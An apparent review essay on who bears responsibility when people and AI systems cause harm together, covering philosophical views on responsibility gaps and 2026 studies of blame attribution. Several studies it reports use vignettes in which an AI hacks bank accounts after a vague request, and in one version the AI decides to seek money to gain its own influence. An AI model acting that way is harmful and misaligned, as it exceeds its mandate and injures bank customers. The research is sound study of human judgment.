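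The original bank case looks much more like the ferry than like Sparrow's bombed soldiers. The developer should have tested the model by district, the bank should have watched its refusal rates, and the officer may have skipped her training. Having several responsible people is not a responsibility gap, but it creates a practical problem for the applicants, because each of the three can blame the other two. A theory of blame won't solve this, because all of them may be fully to blame. The applicants need somebody to decide in advance who has to explain a refusal, who has to fix the model and who has to pay.

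### What each position says about the bank

None of these philosophers discusses the bank, so the verdicts below apply their views to it. In the original case, a simple test would have shown the model's errors in the district. In the phone case, the model goes wrong after careful testing, and the bank finds out within three weeks.

| Position | Original case | Phone case |
|---|---|---|
| Matthias: nobody is responsible without control | Probably the developer, since tests would have found the fault | Nobody, which leaves a gap |
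| Himmelreich and the 2025 chapter: control over the risk is enough | The developer and the bank | Probably the bank, which knew that such a model could go wrong |
| Only unreasonable risks deserve blame | The developer and the bank | Nobody, but there is no gap because it was an accident |
| Nyholm: people and systems collaborate | The people who supervise the model, perhaps including the officer | The same people |
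| Instrument view: people use systems for their own ends | Mainly the bank | Mainly the bank |
| Hakli and Mäkelä: design undermines responsibility | People, but not the model | Not the model, and possibly nobody |
| List: free will needs choice and control | Not the model, which makes no choices | Not the model |
| Too many responsible parties | The developer, the bank and perhaps the officer | The developer and the bank, though for less |

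Nobody in the table blames the lending model. The officer is blamed only where she counts as the model's supervisor or as one of many people at fault, and even then she has an excuse if the bank gave her only ninety seconds per file. The philosophers disagree much more about the phone case, but their disagreement makes little difference to what the bank should do that week. It still has to tell the people who applied by phone what went wrong and reopen their files.

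## Whom do people blame when a person and an AI system cause harm together?

The refused applicants, the bank's managers and the jurors in a lawsuit will blame somebody even though philosophers have not agreed on who is responsible. Two sets of experiments from 2026 tested whom people blame, and their results seem at first to conflict. In one, people blamed an AI system more than the user who had given it a vague instruction. In the other, people held a worker more responsible for an error when her teammate was an AI system than when it was another person.

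### An AI system that robs a bank

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, had people in the UK and the US read a story in which a man called Henry Brown asks a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly". The system considers several options and hacks hundreds of bank accounts, costing the bank and its customers millions of dollars. Readers rated Brown and the AI from 0 to 100 on how much each caused the losses, how much blame each deserved, and how well each could have foreseen the outcome. They also rated how likely the hack would have been without Brown and without the AI.

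In the first study, 50 people rated the AI at 80 and Brown at 42 for causing the losses, and at 78 and 45 for blame. The AI acted last, it was the one that broke the law, and it chose the hacking itself, so any of these could explain the result. The next two studies changed the story to separate these explanations. A different group of roughly 50 to 85 people read each version in the table.

| What happens in the story | Person as cause | AI as cause | Person's blame | AI's blame |
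|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown orders the hacking and the AI obeys | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| Brown asks for money and the AI chooses hacking | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| Brown mentions his political plans, and the AI decides to get money and to hack | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |
| The AI orders the hacking and Brown obeys | 84 | 56 | 87 | 57 |
| The AI asks for money and Brown chooses hacking | 93 | 27 | 94 | 26 |

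When Brown ordered the hacking, people rated him the main cause, although the AI acted last. The but-for test alone doesn't explain this, because they thought the hack about equally unlikely without Brown as without the AI. In an earlier experiment where both agents were people, readers usually named the one who carried out the order as the cause. Carro and Lagnado suggest the results differ because a person can refuse an order, while readers may have seen the AI as a tool under Brown's control.

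In the third version, Brown only tells the AI that he has political ideas and wants to fund a campaign. The AI works out that money would increase its own influence and starts hacking. Brown still got 49 for blame, and it is hard to see what he did wrong. People may be reluctant to give a 0 to somebody the story mentions by name, so comparisons between ratings are safer than the ratings themselves. (His 50 in the second version is easier to understand. In the die-roll experiments, some people used a vague goal to get a dishonest result, and readers may have suspected Brown of the same.)

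People also judged a human more harshly than an AI for the same act. They gave Brown a blame rating of 87 when he hacked on the AI's orders, but gave the AI 47 when it hacked on his. Carro and Lagnado recruited the two groups separately, and the second was about seven years older on average, but these differences probably don't explain a 40-point gap.

### Adding a developer

The fourth study added the AI's developer to the story. In the version where Brown orders the hacking, the developer knows from its tests that the system can suggest attacks on banks, but releases it to beat its competitors. Readers rated Brown's blame at 88, the developer's at 78 and the AI's at 49. In the version where Brown asks only for money, the developer hasn't tested the system properly, and Brown goes grocery shopping while it runs. Readers rated the developer's blame at 82, the AI's at 68 and Brown's at 36.

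When Brown asked only for money, his blame rating was 50 in the version without a developer and about 13 points lower in the version with one. The AI's rating fell by 5, which could be chance. Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding a human to the story changes how people judge the other humans but not the AI. The result also looks like the pie fallacy, because readers rated each party on a separate scale and could have blamed the developer without blaming Brown less.

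The evidence for this is weak, though. Brown's ratings for causation and blame did not fall significantly more than the AI's. The two stories also differed in that only the one without a developer included a court case, in which Brown explained that he wanted money for a political campaign. The first study's story left out the court case too, and there Brown was rated 42 as a cause and 45 for blame. His ratings in the story with a developer were only 4 and 9 points lower than those, which is too little to distinguish from chance in groups of this size.

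Even a real reduction in blame might be reasonable, because a user can normally assume that a company has tested its product and so has less reason to expect a disaster. Readers' ratings of how well Brown could have foreseen the outcome did fall, from 42 to 25. When Brown ordered the hacking, the developer made no difference to his blame, so readers avoided the pie fallacy in that case.

In the fifth study, Carro and Lagnado divided the AI into a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. Brown did the same thing as before, but when he asked only for money, his blame fell from 50 to 28 and his rating as a cause from 51 to 25. The drop is still large compared with the first study. So a lawyer might be able to reduce the blame jurors assign to a user just by describing the system as a chain of separate components.

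### A lending error that nobody could trace

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with 1,801 people. Participants read about a bank employee who assesses loan applications in a team with either an AI system (for half of them) or a colleague (for the rest). An audit then finds the team responsible for an error, but nothing in the story shows which member made it. Participants divided responsibility between the two members using sliders from 0 to 100, so giving more to one meant giving less to the other.

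| The error | Whom participants judged | Share with an AI teammate | Share with a human teammate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory loan limits (study 1) | Themselves | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| Falsified client finances (study 2) | An employee | 64.6 | 51.4 |
| Wrong file numbers (study 2) | An employee | 65.0 | 53.8 |
| Loans that clients couldn't repay (study 3) | Themselves | 58.9 | 48.5 |
| Discriminatory lending (study 4) | Themselves | 55.6 | 45.3 |
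| Discriminatory lending (study 4) | An employee | 64.1 | 55.1 |

In every comparison, the employee's share of the responsibility was 7 to 13 points higher with an AI teammate than with a human one, even when participants imagined that they were the employee. But people didn't always blame the human more than the AI. In the first study, these participants gave themselves slightly less than half of the responsibility when their teammate was an AI.

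Nyilasy and colleagues find it remarkable that people took on more responsibility, since people usually deflect blame. But accepting blame in an imaginary job has no consequences. A loan officer who might be dismissed has much more reason to blame the software.

The researchers did not preregister the studies, meaning they didn't publicly commit to their hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data. This makes it easier to choose, even unintentionally, the analysis that gives the clearest result. They have published their data, though, and the effect appeared in all four studies. It was weakest in the first, where it was only just statistically significant.

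It is also unclear what participants meant by "responsible". One of the three questions in the second study was who should take most of the punishment, and punishing a lending model makes little sense. Some people may have chosen the employee for that reason, without thinking she was more likely to have made the mistake. The first study, which used only one general question about responsibility, found the smallest difference.

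### Does perceived autonomy explain both results?

Carro and Lagnado told participants who chose the harmful means, while Nyilasy and colleagues did not. Both papers explain their results by how free each party seemed to be. If a story shows the AI choosing to hack, people blame it for that choice. If it is unclear who made the mistake, people seem to assume that the human was freer to act differently, and so give her more of the responsibility.

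Some of the evidence supports this. In the second lending study, participants also divided 100 points of freedom between the teammates. They gave the employee about 70 when she worked with an AI and about 53 when she worked with a colleague. This difference statistically accounted for 5 points of the average 12-point rise in her responsibility, so more than half of the effect must have another cause. Participants also thought the AI had less of a mind than a colleague, but neither this nor any feeling that AI threatened their own worth accounted for the effect.

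But Nyilasy and colleagues measured perceived freedom without varying it, so participants who had already decided that the employee was responsible may have justified that judgment by rating her as freer.

The hacking studies only partly fit the explanation. Blame moved from Brown to the AI when the AI chose the hacking, but it hardly changed when the AI chose the goal as well. Perhaps people care about who picked the harmful means, and giving the AI further freedom makes little difference. Brown also got 20 points more blame for choosing to hack than the AI got for the same choice, although the story described the AI's decision as autonomous. We could say that readers didn't believe the description, but if we can always say that, no result could count against the explanation.

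Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, had 300 adults read about a legal recommendation that gave too little weight to mitigating facts, and varied the AI's role in producing it. In the first version, the AI only searched for documents and organised information. In the second, it made a recommendation that a human reviewer could inspect and reject. In the third, it did most of the analysis, and the reviewer mainly checked for obvious procedural errors. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants' ratings of the reviewer's responsibility fell from 5.56 to 4.44 and then 3.87, while their ratings of the AI's responsibility rose from 1.99 to 3.22 and then 4.76.

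The autonomy explanation predicts this, but Liu and Li changed three things at once: what the AI did, how much authority the reviewer had, and how easily she could intervene. So people may have been responding to the reviewer's lack of power rather than the AI's freedom.

A better test would use the lending story and change a single sentence, for example by adding that the AI could approve loans without asking anyone. If perceived autonomy is the explanation, participants should then shift responsibility towards the AI. Nyilasy and colleagues suggest that their effect might even reverse then, but they haven't tested this.

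Autonomy may not fully explain blame outside banking either. According to Carro and Lagnado, earlier studies found that people blame self-driving systems more than human drivers, but blame a robot less than a person or a company for the same farming decision. In healthcare, they report, people judged humans and AI about equally.

### How it feels to act through a machine

The loan officer also has her own sense of whether a refusal was her doing. Psychologists call this the sense of agency, and they distinguish an automatic feeling of "I did that" from the judgement a person makes when she thinks about it afterwards. They can ask people about the judgement, but they usually measure the feeling through an effect called intentional binding. We tend to experience a deliberate action and its result as closer together in time than they were.

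Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026) used both measures in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*. In the second of their two experiments, 47 people played a simple game in which a ghost moved left or right to win or lose points. In some rounds the player pressed an arrow key, the computer said "left" or "right" to match, and the ghost moved that way. In other rounds the player pressed the space bar and the computer picked a direction at random. Players then estimated the time either between the key press and the voice or between the voice and the movement.

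They judged the first interval to be relatively short, as if they had made the computer speak, but not the second. It made no difference whether they had chosen the direction. But when the researchers asked players whether they had caused the ghost to move, they mostly said yes if they had picked the direction and no if the computer had. An earlier experiment with 35 people, who moved a square instead, produced a similar pattern in the interval judgments.

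Didion and colleagues conclude that people don't automatically feel that they caused the final result of an instruction, and that designers should therefore prompt them to think about their responsibility. But the second interval began when the computer spoke, not when the player pressed a key, and the researchers never asked how long the movement took to follow the key press. The result may show only that people don't connect the computer's command with the movement as they would connect their own action with its effect.

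Other researchers doubt that binding measures agency well. In *Intentional binding decreases during learning* (Seghezzi, Parés-Pujolràs and Haggard, 2025), binding weakened as people learned a timing task, at least with some kinds of feedback, although we might expect people to feel more in control as they improve. *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* (2026) reports that binding tracked the sense of agency when people acted with another person, but not when they acted with a computer. If that is right, binding is a less reliable measure of agency when people act with computers, which is the situation this section is about.

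Studies using other measures give mixed results. Didion and colleagues cite an experiment in which a little computer assistance left people's sense of agency intact, but a lot reduced it, even when it helped them reach their goal. But according to *Agency-preserving robotic assistance for grasp slip recovery in body-powered prostheses* (2025), people can feel more in control with robotic help if it improves their performance on a system that responds unpredictably.

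People's feelings also don't reliably predict what they will do. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* describes research on self-driving cars in which people who trusted the car more were less likely to stay alert enough to take over. Most accepted that they were responsible when using the car, but their sense of agency had no significant effect on whether they intended to take control in an emergency.

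A loan officer may feel that the refusals she signs aren't really hers, but that feeling is weak evidence that she lacked control. *Rethinking personhood and agency* (2026) points out that people can feel in control when they aren't, and can feel uninvolved when they play a central part in what happens. Gamblers, for example, bet more when they place the bet themselves, although the odds are the same. A loan officer who has signed hundreds of refusals may feel nothing about the next one, but the applicant still loses the loan if she signs.

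### What ordinary blame is evidence of

Carro and Lagnado note that legal decisions about causation often rest on common sense, so experiments like theirs may help predict what a jury will do. The prediction is rough, because their participants read a few paragraphs on their own for less than a pound. Jurors hear evidence from both sides, receive instructions from a judge and must persuade one another.

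These judgements do not necessarily show who deserves blame. They seem most trustworthy when people know what happened and respond to something that ought to affect blame. Readers blamed Brown much more when he ordered the hacking than when he asked only for money, which is consistent with nearly any theory of blame. But they also blamed him much less when the story divided the AI into two parts, a difference that no theory of blame would justify.

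People may also be mistaken about the facts. If they assume that a human working with an AI system has plenty of freedom to overrule it, they will blame her too much when she doesn't. Carro and Lagnado similarly worry that people may credit humans with more control over advanced AI than those humans have.

Carro and Lagnado say their results count against the idea of a responsibility gap, because people still hold humans causally responsible when an AI chooses the means. But the developer in their stories was always careless or worse, so there was somebody to blame. Testing the idea would require a story in which the developer had checked the system properly. Even if people blamed that developer too, this wouldn't show that the developer deserved blame.

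Ratings of the AI's blame also need interpreting. Most philosophers deny that current systems can deserve blame, yet readers gave an AI that chose hacking a blame rating of 74 out of 100. The scale doesn't show whether they thought the AI deserved blame or meant only that the fault lay with it, as we might say that a crash was the fault of the brakes.

Nyilasy and colleagues warn that people could unfairly blame workers just for being paired with an AI, which would make the workers moral crumple zones. Liu and Li's results are more encouraging, since readers held the reviewer less responsible when they knew she had done little more than check the procedure. In a lawsuit over the refused loans, jurors who heard only that "an officer reviewed every file" would probably overestimate how much she could have done. Her lawyer would need to tell them that she had ninety seconds per file, and that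 nothing on her screen showed how few of the old loans came from that district.
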